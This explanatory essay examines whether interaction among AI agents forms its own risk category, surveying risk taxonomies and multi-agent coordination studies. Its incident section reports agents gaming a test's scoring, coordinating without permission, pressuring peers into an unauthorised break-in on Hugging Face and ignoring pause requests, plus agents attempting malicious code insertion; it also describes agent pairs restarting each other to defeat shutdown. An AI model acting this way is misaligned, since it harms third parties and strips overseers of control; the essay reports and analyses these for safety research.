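If two governments order their agents to attack each other and the agents obey, it seems odd to blame the agents. People fought wars long before they had AI, and obedient weapons don't make war a new kind of catastrophe. Christiano takes a similar view of cooperation in general, expecting reasonably aligned AI systems to have much the same coordination problems that people already have. Christiano also thinks work on human institutions usually deserves more attention than technical research on groups of learning agents. Critch thinks AI changes these problems in important ways and that technical inventions could help people cooperate.

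However, most parties to a conflict want something other than destruction, such as territory or a contract, and would rather get it without fighting. A government that uses AI to destroy a city because it wants the city destroyed intends the harm. If a government instead tells its agent never to back down and a war follows, it may have been reckless, but it has not misused the agent in the sense of using it to cause harm it intended.

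The principals might not even be reckless. Suppose two countries have AI systems that are excellent at planning military operations, and their generals assume the systems are equally good at bargaining. Each system recommends a public commitment to retaliate automatically, and honestly tells its generals that this will deter the other side. Then an accident triggers one commitment, which triggers the other, and the fighting spreads too quickly for anyone to stop it. At every step, the generals and the systems were trying to protect their own country.

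Critics find this story implausible because a system powerful enough to be put in charge of a war should also be able to foresee such an obvious danger. They also doubt that leaders would irreversibly hand over control of nuclear weapons. These are good reasons to think it unlikely, but leaders can misjudge where a system is weak, especially if they have seen it do well at other tasks. Even if they could take back control, they might be afraid to do so in the middle of a war.

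Blame is also a poor guide to prevention. After a pile-up in fog, a court may find that every driver was following too closely, and the road authority may still install fog warnings. Similarly, we can hold both governments responsible for a war and still ask whether a different arrangement between their agents would have prevented it.

Still, the argument sets a fair limit on what belongs in a new category. If the same two governments would have fought the same war with human officers, interaction among AI agents did not cause it. Anyone who blames the interaction should be able to name something the agents changed, such as the speed of events or the number of people who had a chance to say no.

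### What went wrong in the best-known incidents?

The critics' last argument is that the most prominent multi-agent incidents of 2025 and 2026 all involved agents that someone misused or that broke out of the limits set for them.

The largest began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of agents it meant to keep isolated from one another and from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some may have had no solution. A stuck agent left a request for help where others could read it. More than 50 agents joined the conversation within a few hours, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed were among those 198.

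Over about five days, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test. They had already found a way to produce the right answers, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had got them as well. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

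No principal intended this harm, but the agents were not doing what OpenAI had asked, so the break-in is not a pure case. It was a loss of control in the ordinary sense. Whether it meets a formal definition depends on the definition, because OpenAI began to stop the tests once an alert led it to the agents' activity on 19 July. The European Union's definition, which doesn't require that control be costly to regain, fits better than the one in the *International AI Safety Report*.

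Interaction still seems to have made a large difference. METR found that the group reached several milestones that an agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone, even with much more time. Some experiments required an agent to risk failing its own task to help the others. Agents acting as recruiters looked for those with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One agent gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

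The messages also seem to have weakened the agents' restraint. Many recognised that the attack was unauthorised and unethical, but joined partly to help their "peers". Of 533 agents already using the message board when the attack began, over 90% soon took part. One agent hesitated over whether it was allowed to run code on Hugging Face's systems, until another messaged it to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and did not join.

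It is hard to tell how much of the misbehaviour resulted from the agents interacting. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have used their peers as an excuse for something they were inclined to do anyway. METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts. They could not tell how much the coordination had helped or distracted the agents. The agents also got in one another's way, and some ignored requests to pause.

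OpenAI's findings offer some support to both sides. In a later experiment described in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model's tendency to break into other systems fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. This suggests that ordinary precautions for individual models can prevent much of this behaviour. But OpenAI names four patterns behind the incident: cheating to earn a reward, persisting with impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting other agents' goals. An agent with no other agents to interact with can do only the first two. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training agents to work in teams.

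The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found something similar on a smaller scale later that month. It had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of any resulting real-world harm.

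Here, too, the agents went beyond what their principal had asked. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and had not told them to leave outsiders alone, and mistakes in some of the instructions led them to believe the challenge had no legitimate solution. Still, people do not normally expect to have to tell an agent not to deceive strangers. Interaction between agents mattered less than in the attack on Hugging Face. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents used accounts it had left behind. But most of the activity came from a single agent, which might have done much the same alone.

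The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is easier to classify. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the hackers targeted about 30 organisations and used Claude to automate 80–90% of the work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. This was misuse, and dividing the work among several agents made it easier, because an agent that saw only a harmless-looking part of the campaign had less reason to refuse.

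| Incident | Why it is not a pure case | What interaction added |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | The agents did not do what OpenAI asked | Shared discoveries, divided labour and encouragement to continue |
| Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, July 2026 | The agents did not do what AISI asked, and one agent took most of the unauthorised actions | Later agents could use what an earlier one had left behind |
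| Espionage campaign, disclosed November 2025 | The hackers intended the harm | No single agent had to see the purpose of the whole campaign |

So the critics are right about all three incidents. But these incidents could hardly have tested the claim about faithful agents with rival principals, because a single organisation ran all the agents in each one. A disaster like that of the two boards requires agents that work for different people and serve them well, and such agents have had much less time to do damage.

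People may also be slower to notice a pure case. An AI company investigates when one of its agents breaks a rule, and the victim of a break-in complains. If nobody breaks a rule, the result may look like an ordinary market downturn. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, US regulators took nearly five months to publish their full explanation. This possible delay is a reason not to make too much of the lack of known pure cases, but it isn't evidence that any have happened.

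### Can a group be unsafe if all its members are safe?

Anderson draws a different lesson from the incidents. Writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation and AI, Anderson argues that safety is often "non-compositional". This means that a group of agents can lack a safety property that every member has, or have a dangerous ability that no member has. If that is right, a company could test each of its agents thoroughly, find nothing wrong, and still be in danger when it lets them work together.

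One such property is corrigibility, the willingness of an agent to let people correct it or switch it off. Anderson cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that agents can be corrigible individually but not as a group. Suppose two agents keep a website running. Each shuts down when told to, but also has instructions to restart the other if it stops. An operator who switches off one agent and then the other will find the first one running again, even though neither agent has disobeyed. The operator could switch both off at the same moment, but that would be much harder with ten thousand agents on computers around the world.

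Groups of AI agents may also behave worse than their members. Shen and colleagues, whom Anderson also cites, found that organisations of agents often acted less ethically than the same underlying model did alone. The evidence that groups are more capable is more mixed. In a comparison by Anthropic, agents searching for software flaws as a group found about as many as agents searching separately with the same amount of computation. Anderson expects coordination to matter more in real attacks, where speed counts and agents can use each other's discoveries to decide where to look.

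Anderson also expects unauthorised groups to have more ambitious goals than agents in general, because agents can usually achieve modest goals alone and have more reason to recruit others for ambitious ones. The agents that attacked Hugging Face partly fit this pattern. They mostly looked for other agents after getting stuck, but they still had the modest goal of cheating on a test. Reassuringly, a study by Papadopoulos and colleagues found that people can currently limit the spread of misaligned ideas between agents fairly easily.

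Most of this supports broadening the idea of loss of control rather than adding a third category. The operator of the website has lost control of the pair of agents, even though each one obeys. A critic can accept that and conclude that people should test and monitor groups as well as individual agents. Anderson considers two explanations for the attack on Hugging Face: contact with the group made each agent less aligned, or the group was itself a kind of agent, less aligned than its members. Under either explanation, people failed to control what the agents did together.

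But it would be a mistake to treat every group as a single agent. If the two fishing companies' agents count as one system, then a single system emptied the lake. By the same reasoning, no disaster could meet the condition that no single system would have caused it alone. The third category would be empty by definition, as it is when "aligned" means that everything turns out well. Critch chose not to describe competitive processes as agents because he thought it would cause more confusion than it was worth.

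Unlike the operator of the website, either fishing company can switch off its agent whenever it likes, and the agent will stay off. The agents keep fishing because each company expects to lose if it stops alone. A wider idea of loss of control covers this only if it includes people who could act but are afraid to, and by that standard people have often lost control of things that had nothing to do with AI.

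Critch thinks that an explanation based on agents and one based on competitive pressure can both be true, just as chemistry and biology can both describe a human body. The choice of explanation affects which remedy people try first. With the group walking to a restaurant, for instance, it is sometimes easier to persuade everybody to eat somewhere else than to stop one person. The same may be true of companies that would each hold back if the others did.

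## The case that interaction is a cause behind many risks

If competitive pressure and the behaviour of single agents can both explain the same disaster, it may be a mistake to list them as alternatives. On a third view, interaction among AI systems produces or worsens many kinds of harm, so it doesn't belong beside misuse and loss of control as another kind. Drought similarly makes an arsonist's match and a camper's stove much more dangerous, but it doesn't start forest fires, so it would be odd to list it with arson, carelessness and lightning as a way they start.

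### The last step before a disaster

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected to the habit of dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents. ("Accidents" then covered any harm from AI systems behaving in unintended ways, including most of what people now call loss of control.) Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, when a person misuses the technology or a system goes wrong. The chain of causes is often much longer, and people could break it earlier.

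Their historical example is the First World War. On one prominent account, which historians still debate, Europe's railways helped cause the war even though they worked as intended and nobody misused them. Train schedules interlocked so tightly that a country had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which put pressure even on governments that only wanted to defend themselves.

AI could change a situation in a similar way. Nuclear powers deter attacks partly by keeping some weapons where an enemy can't destroy them, for example on submarines. If AI helped one country track another's submarines, the second country might feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, before it lost them. Any war that followed might not involve AI systems.

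The situation also affects how people build AI. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed somebody after engineers had switched off its emergency brake. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the brake to prevent the crash. The engineers had worried that a car that braked too readily would look bad beside competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

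Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking whether a risk would change if one person or system had behaved differently. In many situations it would stay about the same, just as removing one skier from a dangerous slope does little to prevent an avalanche. It is then more useful to find out what made the situation dangerous, such as how the slope became so steep.

The Uber crash only partly fits this description. If one engineer had left the automatic braking on, the victim would probably have lived. But the team would still have been under pressure, and might have disabled another safety feature next. Structure seems to explain how often such crashes happen better than it explains any one of them.

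A national regulator can relieve this kind of pressure by binding all companies at once, but no authority can do the same for countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would choose autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". Zwetsloot and Dafoe still have some hope, because rivals have restrained dangerous technologies before, as with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

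They call structure a perspective that complements the other two, rather than a third category. This more modest claim is wise, because almost every event has some structural cause if one looks back far enough. A later essay, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, says that one could define a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important, but that its boundaries would be vague.

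Structural risk also covers more than interaction among AI agents. Even if the system that tracks submarines were the only AI system in the world, the other country would have just as much reason to be afraid.

### Accidents without a culprit

Engineers have long known that ordinary parts can fail together in ways that nobody expected. Maas (2018) applied this idea to AI in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, using a theory that Charles Perrow developed after the Three Mile Island nuclear meltdown. Perrow argued that people should expect accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, and he called such accidents "normal".

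A system is complex in this sense if its parts affect one another in ways that its operators cannot directly see. It is tightly coupled if it has no slack between its parts, so a problem in one immediately causes a problem in the next. A dinner in which every dish needs the same oven is tightly coupled, because one late roast delays everything else.

Maas expected many AI systems to be worse than nuclear plants in both respects. Their workings are often opaque, and they can act faster than people can intervene. They also contain ordinary software errors, and Maas cites estimates of 15 to 50 per 1,000 lines of code. Opacity may also hide the near misses that operators usually learn from, so a long run of good results could be poor evidence of safety.

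Safety features don't always help, because a monitor or an automatic cut-out can itself fail unnoticed, and people who trust it may take greater risks. In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot air-defence systems misidentified friendly aircraft and shot them down. Human operators nominally had to approve such actions but tended to trust the machine.

AI systems can be less prone to these accidents when their decisions pass through slow human institutions that have time to notice errors, as with prison sentences. It can also help when everyone involved wants the systems to be safe and has a reason to share lessons, as in healthcare. Neither protection works well on a battlefield, where speed is an advantage and each side tries to deceive the other's systems. Maas therefore takes seriously the possibility of a "flash war", in which rival systems escalate a conflict unexpectedly, much as trading programs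 have caused sudden crashes in share prices.

Maas calls large cascading errors inevitable, but we can't infer from this how often they will happen or how bad they will be. An accident that is certain to happen once in 10,000 years need not worry us much. The argument is more useful as a guide to prevention. Maas's suggestions include adding slack between systems, sharing incident reports and using a greater variety of AI designs. Variety makes it less likely that all systems will fail at once, but it can also cause miscoordination, as when drivers who follow different rules meet an ambulance.

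Maas didn't propose a new category for risks from interaction. Cascades go under "accident", and the other heading, "(ab)use", covers both malicious use and the effects of many people using AI for ordinary purposes. A flash war would therefore count as an accident and the empty lake probably as (ab)use, although both could be pure cases.

### Catastrophe by accumulation

Perrow's accidents happen quickly, but harms can also build up over decades. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" catastrophes from "accumulative" ones. In a decisive catastrophe, a very powerful AI system abruptly destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In an accumulative one, many smaller harms gradually weaken society until some event causes an irreversible collapse. Climate change similarly results from many emissions that are each too small to matter alone.

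In Kasirzadeh's main scenario, the world of 2040 suffers from several problems at once. Convincing fakes have made public debate nearly impossible. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of all wealth. Governments watch everyone, household devices are easy to hack, and trading programs have made markets unstable. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash the markets, and people riot. Because they no longer trust their governments or one another, they cannot organise a recovery, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

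This isn't a pure case, because the attack that sets off the collapse must be either misuse or loss of control. But the same attack on a healthier society might have caused only a few terrible weeks. The scenario is therefore a good example of interaction working like drought, which determines how far a fire spreads once something else has started it.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that no earlier civilisation was as interconnected as ours, and gives the example of COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. This is true, but interconnection also lets countries help each other. They shared vaccines and research during the pandemic, and the world economy recovered.

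Another objection is that nobody could track so many small harms well enough to predict a collapse. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity a strength of the theory, since the real world is complex too, and calls for networks of regulators to monitor different sectors and share warning signs. But the paper does not settle how to find the thresholds that would make a warning useful. Kasirzadeh also sees no inherent reason to think accumulation less plausible than a decisive catastrophe, which is a reason to study accumulation but gives little evidence about its probability.

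*Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists accumulation among several "credible independent catastrophic risks", along with misuse of aligned AI. Other work may treat accumulation as a cause of other risks instead.

### Where existing lists put a pure case

Several well-known lists of AI risks face this problem. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) is written for a general audience. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's thinking about severe harm from AI that matches very skilled people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* and the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks collected from other researchers' lists, each have their own scheme.

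| List | Main groups | What divides them | Where a pure case would fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Malicious use, AI race, organisational risks, rogue AIs | The source of the danger | AI race, if competition caused it |
| Shah and colleagues | Misuse, misalignment, mistakes, structural risks | The type of remedy, which depends largely on who means harm | Structural risks if it is slow, unclear if it is fast |
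| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malicious use, malfunctions, systemic risks | Intent, failure of a system, or effects of widespread use | Systemic risks, though no chapter covers it |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Seven domains containing 24 entries | Subject | Entry 7.6, multi-agent risks |

Hendrycks and colleagues divide the risks into four groups, whose causes they describe as intentional, structural, accidental and internal to the AI. Their "AI race" group covers competition that leads people to use unsafe systems or hand over control, even though this is in nobody's interest. For example, military leaders might accept a 10% chance of losing control of their AI weapons if they thought holding back meant a 99% chance of losing a war.

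The same group contains their story of an automated war, which resembles the one about two countries that commit to automatic retaliation. This war starts when a system wrongly detects an attack. That malfunction means it isn't a pure case either, but the race explains why countries that would all prefer less automation had handed so much control to automated systems. Collusion fits the group badly because colluding agents compete too little.

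Shah and colleagues come closer to describing a pure case. They define structural risks as harms from interactions among people, organisations or AI systems that changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented. They would class most of the failures that concerned Critch and Krueger as structural. But later in the paper they limit structural risks to harms whose causes last long enough to give people, in principle, plenty of time to respond.

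A flash war would not qualify. It would not clearly be a "mistake" either, since the paper defines a mistake as a short series of outputs from a system that directly causes harm without the system knowing. In a flash war, each system's outputs might be harmless if the other systems didn't respond. This gap is consistent with the paper, which describes its areas as "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive".

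Shah and colleagues also point out that examining a model can be enough to detect misalignment for particular inputs, but detecting the other three kinds of risk requires examining how people use it. For a pure case, that also means examining the other agents.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies loss of control as a malfunction. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarises malfunctions as systems failing or operating outside their intended limits, and systemic risks as wider harms to society from widespread use. A pure case can only belong under systemic risks, but the two chapters on those risks cover jobs and human autonomy.

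The MIT repository is the only one of the four with an entry for multi-agent risks. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Slattery and colleagues combined 74 earlier frameworks and found that most of their 1,725 risks fitted into 24 entries. The multi-agent entry, 7.6, is in the domain for failures and limitations of AI systems, while "competitive dynamics" is in the domain for social, economic and environmental harms. The two boards that stop asking for approval could go under either entry. Slattery and colleagues assigned each risk to the most relevant entry but did not claim that the entries never overlap. For example, an AI system that helps make a biological weapon could go under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities".

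Other lists divide AI incidents by what they harm. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) groups them under headings such as human rights, physical safety and economic assets. An incident caused purely by interaction among AI systems could fall under any of these headings, since interaction can cause deaths as well as financial losses.

### Can a complete list still be misleading?

It is easy to make a list exhaustive by choosing a yes-or-no question and giving each answer its own group. Asking whether somebody intended the harm sorts every disaster into misuse or accident, but only because "accident" means "everything else". Dividing deaths into murders and all others may be enough for a detective, but it puts heart attacks and drownings in the same group, and a doctor needs to distinguish them.

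The conditions for a pure case work as a longer series of such questions:

1. Did a principal intend the harm? If so, it was misuse.
2. If not, did a system fail to do what its principal asked? If so, it was loss of control or an ordinary malfunction.
3. If not, could a single system have caused the harm alone? If so, it was a side effect of a system that worked as intended, like the one that tracks submarines. If not, it was a pure case.

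This list is also exhaustive. Its groups don't overlap, but only because the sorting stops at the first "yes". Suppose criminals use a thousand agents for an attack that would have failed with one. The attack counts as misuse at the first question, so nobody reaches the question about interaction. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's complaint about the last causal step applies here as well. A list like this can identify disasters that only interaction could have caused, but it can't show how many others interaction made possible or worse.

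In a discussion of *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter places negligence between accident and misuse. A company that skips safety tests to beat a rival doesn't intend any harm, but calling the result an accident may seem too forgiving. Rohin Shah, first author of the DeepMind paper, replies that people do blame companies for accidents, as they blamed Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes. He thinks "structural" suggests more strongly than "accident" that no particular person or organisation was at fault.

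Classifying risks by fault can therefore give a different result from classifying them by intent. Neither board intended to make both poorer. But one observer may blame both boards for giving up oversight, while another blames neither because each had good reason to fear its rival. If "structural" means that nobody was at fault, these observers will classify the same event differently.

Overlap also matters when people add risks together. In the survey that used the repository's 24 entries, experts gave each one at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even with practical precautions. At 5% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 71% if the 24 risks were independent, but only 5% if they all described the same possible catastrophe. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between, and listing a cause alongside its effects makes it harder to estimate.

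### Should a cause with its own remedy have its own name?

People who want a separate category can accept most of this argument and still keep the category. A death certificate may list cholera or typhoid and never dirty water, but a city that wants fewer such deaths still needs someone in charge of its water. Interaction among AI systems may likewise need its own specialists, because people who know how to align a model or catch a criminal may know little about setting rules for a market full of agents.

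If a list of risks is meant to help people decide what to do, a cause can belong on it even if it overlaps with other entries. Some existing lists are already based on this reasoning. Shah and colleagues group risks by the remedies they need, and Hendrycks and colleagues choose sources of risk that "warrant intervention".

But a shared name is only useful if the risks it covers have something in common. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their technical plan partly because each may need its own solution. Their examples include companion chatbots that distract people from more genuine pursuits, dictatorships that use AI to stay in power, and the gradual transfer of political decisions to machines. These have little in common except that a single AI developer would struggle to fix them.

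The term "multi-agent risk" has a milder form of the same problem, since miscoordination, conflict and collusion need different remedies. Better communication between agents might help two self-driving cars avoid a crash, but it might also help two pricing programs keep prices high. Three separate names are therefore more useful than a single name for choosing a remedy.

The comparison with drought also has a limit. Drought makes fires worse, but it can also ruin a harvest without any fire. The two boards' loss is like the ruined harvest, because it doesn't depend on anyone misusing an agent or losing control of one. So, at least in principle, interaction could cause harm even if misuse and loss of control were prevented. Whether such cases need their own category depends on how common and how large they will be in practice. There may be few of them if capable agents learn to make the deals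 that the boards' agents failed to make.

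## Do coordination failures disappear as AI systems become more capable?

Cooperation should be easiest for agents that share a goal, because they don't have to negotiate first. Hammond and colleagues expect failures among such agents to fade as AI improves. If capable agents often fail even when they share a goal, there is less reason to expect capability to help agents whose principals are rivals. Tests from 2026 show real progress, but it is much less consistent than one might expect from systems that write software and prove theorems.

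### Why agents with one goal still fail

Hammond and colleagues point out that a shared task often has many good solutions that don't fit together, so agents that each perform well alone can still fail as a pair. The right move depends on what the partner does. In a purely competitive game, by contrast, designers can build a good player without knowing its opponent. For example, someone who picks rock, paper or scissors at random will break even on average against anybody.

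For example, in the driving experiment described earlier, two copies of GPT-3.5 nearly always cleared the way for an emergency vehicle until the researchers trained them on the opposite rules of two countries.

GPT-3.5 was already old when the experiment appeared in 2025. A current model might work out from the road signs which country it was in and follow the local rule. But greater capability helps less when there is no rule to find. If two cars meet in a tunnel too narrow for them to pass, either could back out, and nothing about the tunnel determines which one should.

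Agents that meet repeatedly can develop conventions, just as people who pass each other in the same tunnel every morning soon get used to keeping to one side. Agents that meet only once have to communicate or guess. Communication usually works when they share a goal, but they must first notice that they need to coordinate, and they need time to do it. Hammond and colleagues therefore expect failures to persist even as AI systems become more capable, in settings where decisions take a split second or communication requires too many resources.

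Even agents that meet repeatedly may learn the wrong lesson, because it can be unclear whose action caused a result. Suppose one agent controls a building's heating and another its ventilation. Both change their settings in the same week, and the energy bill falls. If the heating change saved a lot and the ventilation change wasted a little, both agents will conclude that they did well, and the waste will continue.

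### Guessing what a stranger will do

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) studied how agents cooperate with an unfamiliar partner when they can't talk first. In one of the nine games, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, behind a wall, has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal by switching a light on or off without losing points, or she can give up 5 points to remove the wall. Either player can also drop out for a point or less.

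Alice and Bob have never agreed on what the light means, so Bob has only about a 50% chance of reading it correctly. Signalling is better than removing the wall only if that chance is above 75%. Alice should therefore remove the wall, which guarantees 5 points.

Many leading models used the light instead. Gemini 3 Pro treated the cat as the normal meaning of "on", while GPT-5.2 treated the dog as the natural meaning. Gemini also wrote in its reasoning that there was no inherent reason to prefer either one.

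Greater capability did not reliably help. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, found the best strategy, while Qwen3-Max, with about a trillion parameters, did much worse. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 more likely to remove the wall, but some smaller models did worse the longer they reasoned. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2. When GPT-5.2 was told that its partner was an identical copy, the rate at which it removed the wall fell from about 75% to about 5%. It then switched the light on no matter which animal it saw, so the light gave Bob no information.

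One possible explanation is that a more capable agent can think of more conventions and more reasons why its partner must have thought of the same one. *Nocturne* (2022), which introduced a driving simulator, had already raised a similar possibility. It found no clash of conventions when it mixed agents from separate training runs, but suggested that clashes might appear once agents became skilled enough to learn arbitrary ways of deciding who goes first.

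These games are deliberately simple, while strangers in real life can usually use laws, customs or a few seconds of conversation to coordinate. Still, Hayler and colleagues point to a 2024 incident in which two self-driving cars failed to coordinate even though Waymo ran both.

### Does it help to let agents talk?

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 programming tasks based on 12 real software libraries. Each agent had to add one feature. The two features were compatible but usually required changes to the same parts of the code. The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other at any time. They succeeded only if their combined code passed the tests for both features.

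Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks. A single agent that had to add both features succeeded about twice as often.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. This reduced clashes over who would edit which lines, but it didn't significantly raise the success rate. One pair carefully divided up the lines but never discussed what values their code should use. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes an exchange in which one agent warned that its partner's plan would cause a clash. The partner acknowledged the warning and overwrote the first agent's code anyway.

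Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures by hand. In 42% of them, an agent knew its partner's plan but acted as if the partner would not carry it out. In another 32%, an agent broke a promise or made one that its partner couldn't check. The remaining 26% were breakdowns in communication itself, such as an unanswered question. They suspect that training is partly responsible, because it teaches models to distrust claims they can't verify. This is sensible with users who may mislead them, but a partner working on a separate copy of the work often can't prove what it says.

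Larger groups did worse. On a set of 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30% with four. We would expect some decline if each extra agent brings an extra feature that has to work. But if the agents had succeeded or failed independently, the two-agent rate would imply about 57% for three agents and 47% for four. The actual rates were lower, so the agents also seem to have interfered with one another's work.

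*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on small mazes. Two agents each saw only half of the squares and had to agree on every move. Nearly all the models did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when working alone with both half-maps. In one failure, an agent gave positions as row and then column, while its partner read them as column and then row. The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) look the same either way, so the agents had no early sign of the mismatch.

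Stronger models usually made fewer such mistakes. On a scale where 1 means reaching the goal, pairs of OpenAI's o3 averaged 0.88 and pairs of the weaker GPT-4.1-mini averaged 0.39, although each model could solve mazes alone. In one example, o3 began by explaining exactly how it would number the squares. When o3 wrote only the opening message and left the rest to two weaker agents, their results improved substantially.

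*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) suggests that agents can combine partial information well but perform worse when they have to work together. When a single agent received both agents' partial information, it kept 93–99% of the score it achieved with the complete information. Across eleven models, 80–86% of the loss appeared only when two agents had to do the work jointly. Changing the instructions recovered a substantial part of this loss, so the agents were evidently capable of working together better than they did.

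### Newer models clash less, partly by working apart

Anthropic compared several generations of its own models by asking groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game in 12 hours. The agents shared a forum and a code repository. In groups of 80, the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively, but few were merged into the shared version. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

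Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, largely because their agents worked separately. The typical agent wrote nearly all the code in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 shared a lot of code and still got most of its changes accepted. Appointing a chief executive or assigning roles made little difference, and all the games were bad.

Dividing up the work so that nobody has to cooperate closely is often sensible, and human teams do it too. But not every task can be divided. For example, two drivers who reach a junction at the same time have to share it.

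In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents had to pool what they knew to choose the better of two options, such as two properties to buy. The facts known to all four favoured the worse option, but each agent also had private facts that mattered more. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so only 17–36% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

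Anthropic concludes that "coordination doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence", but its results only partly support this. Scores for pooling facts rose with the models' general ability, and the jump to 85% is large. But even the best groups got about one in seven choices wrong on questions that a single well-informed agent found easy.

### When each person has an agent

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested a situation that is likely to become common, in which several people's agents need the same resource. They compared a team with one agent per person to a coordinator, a single agent that served everybody. The 77 scenarios covered four settings:

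- researchers sharing a budget for AI computation
- programmers trying to get fixes into a release before a deadline
- urgent patients seeking appointments at a fully booked clinic
- friends arranging a group meal or trip

These agents don't strictly share a goal, because each serves its own user. Many of the failures are therefore closer to conflict than to miscoordination, as Hammond and colleagues define the terms. But the scenarios left plenty of room for compromise, and the agents often failed to reach one even when they weren't arguing.

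The table shows results for two of the five models. Scores for the budget and the release are percentages of the best possible result. Clinic scores measure how often the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one. "Scattered" means the facts about a patient arrived over several calls.

| Setting | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
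|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, facts in one call | 83% | 71% | 89% | 85% |
| Clinic, scattered facts | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |

With the shared budget, many agents did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share that ever acted fell from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 66% to 10% for Sonnet 5. Some other models' agents were too active. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. However, the group usually did better in runs with this interference.

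In the clinic, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81% of the time when their agents could read shared patient notes but not message one another, compared with about 70% when they could do both. Missing information usually wasn't the reason they failed. At least one agent had all the facts by the end in 80% of the cases where a team failed to book a patient with scattered information in time. Many of these agents had offered a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Clearer instructions raised the teams' success rate across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the coordinator's 84.3%.

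For group meals and trips, the coordinator honoured a user's special request about twice as often as the teams. The request was nearly always sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had seen it before ordering in only 47–67% of cases. Some requests concerned safety, such as eating early because of a medication schedule.

A coordinator with all the facts and complete control is not always a realistic alternative, since rival companies would be unlikely to give both to one agent. The comparison still measures what people lose by using separate agents. Paliskara and colleagues are releasing 74 of the scenarios as a benchmark, MAMUBench, which can be used to track whether that loss shrinks with later models.

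### Is the gap closing?

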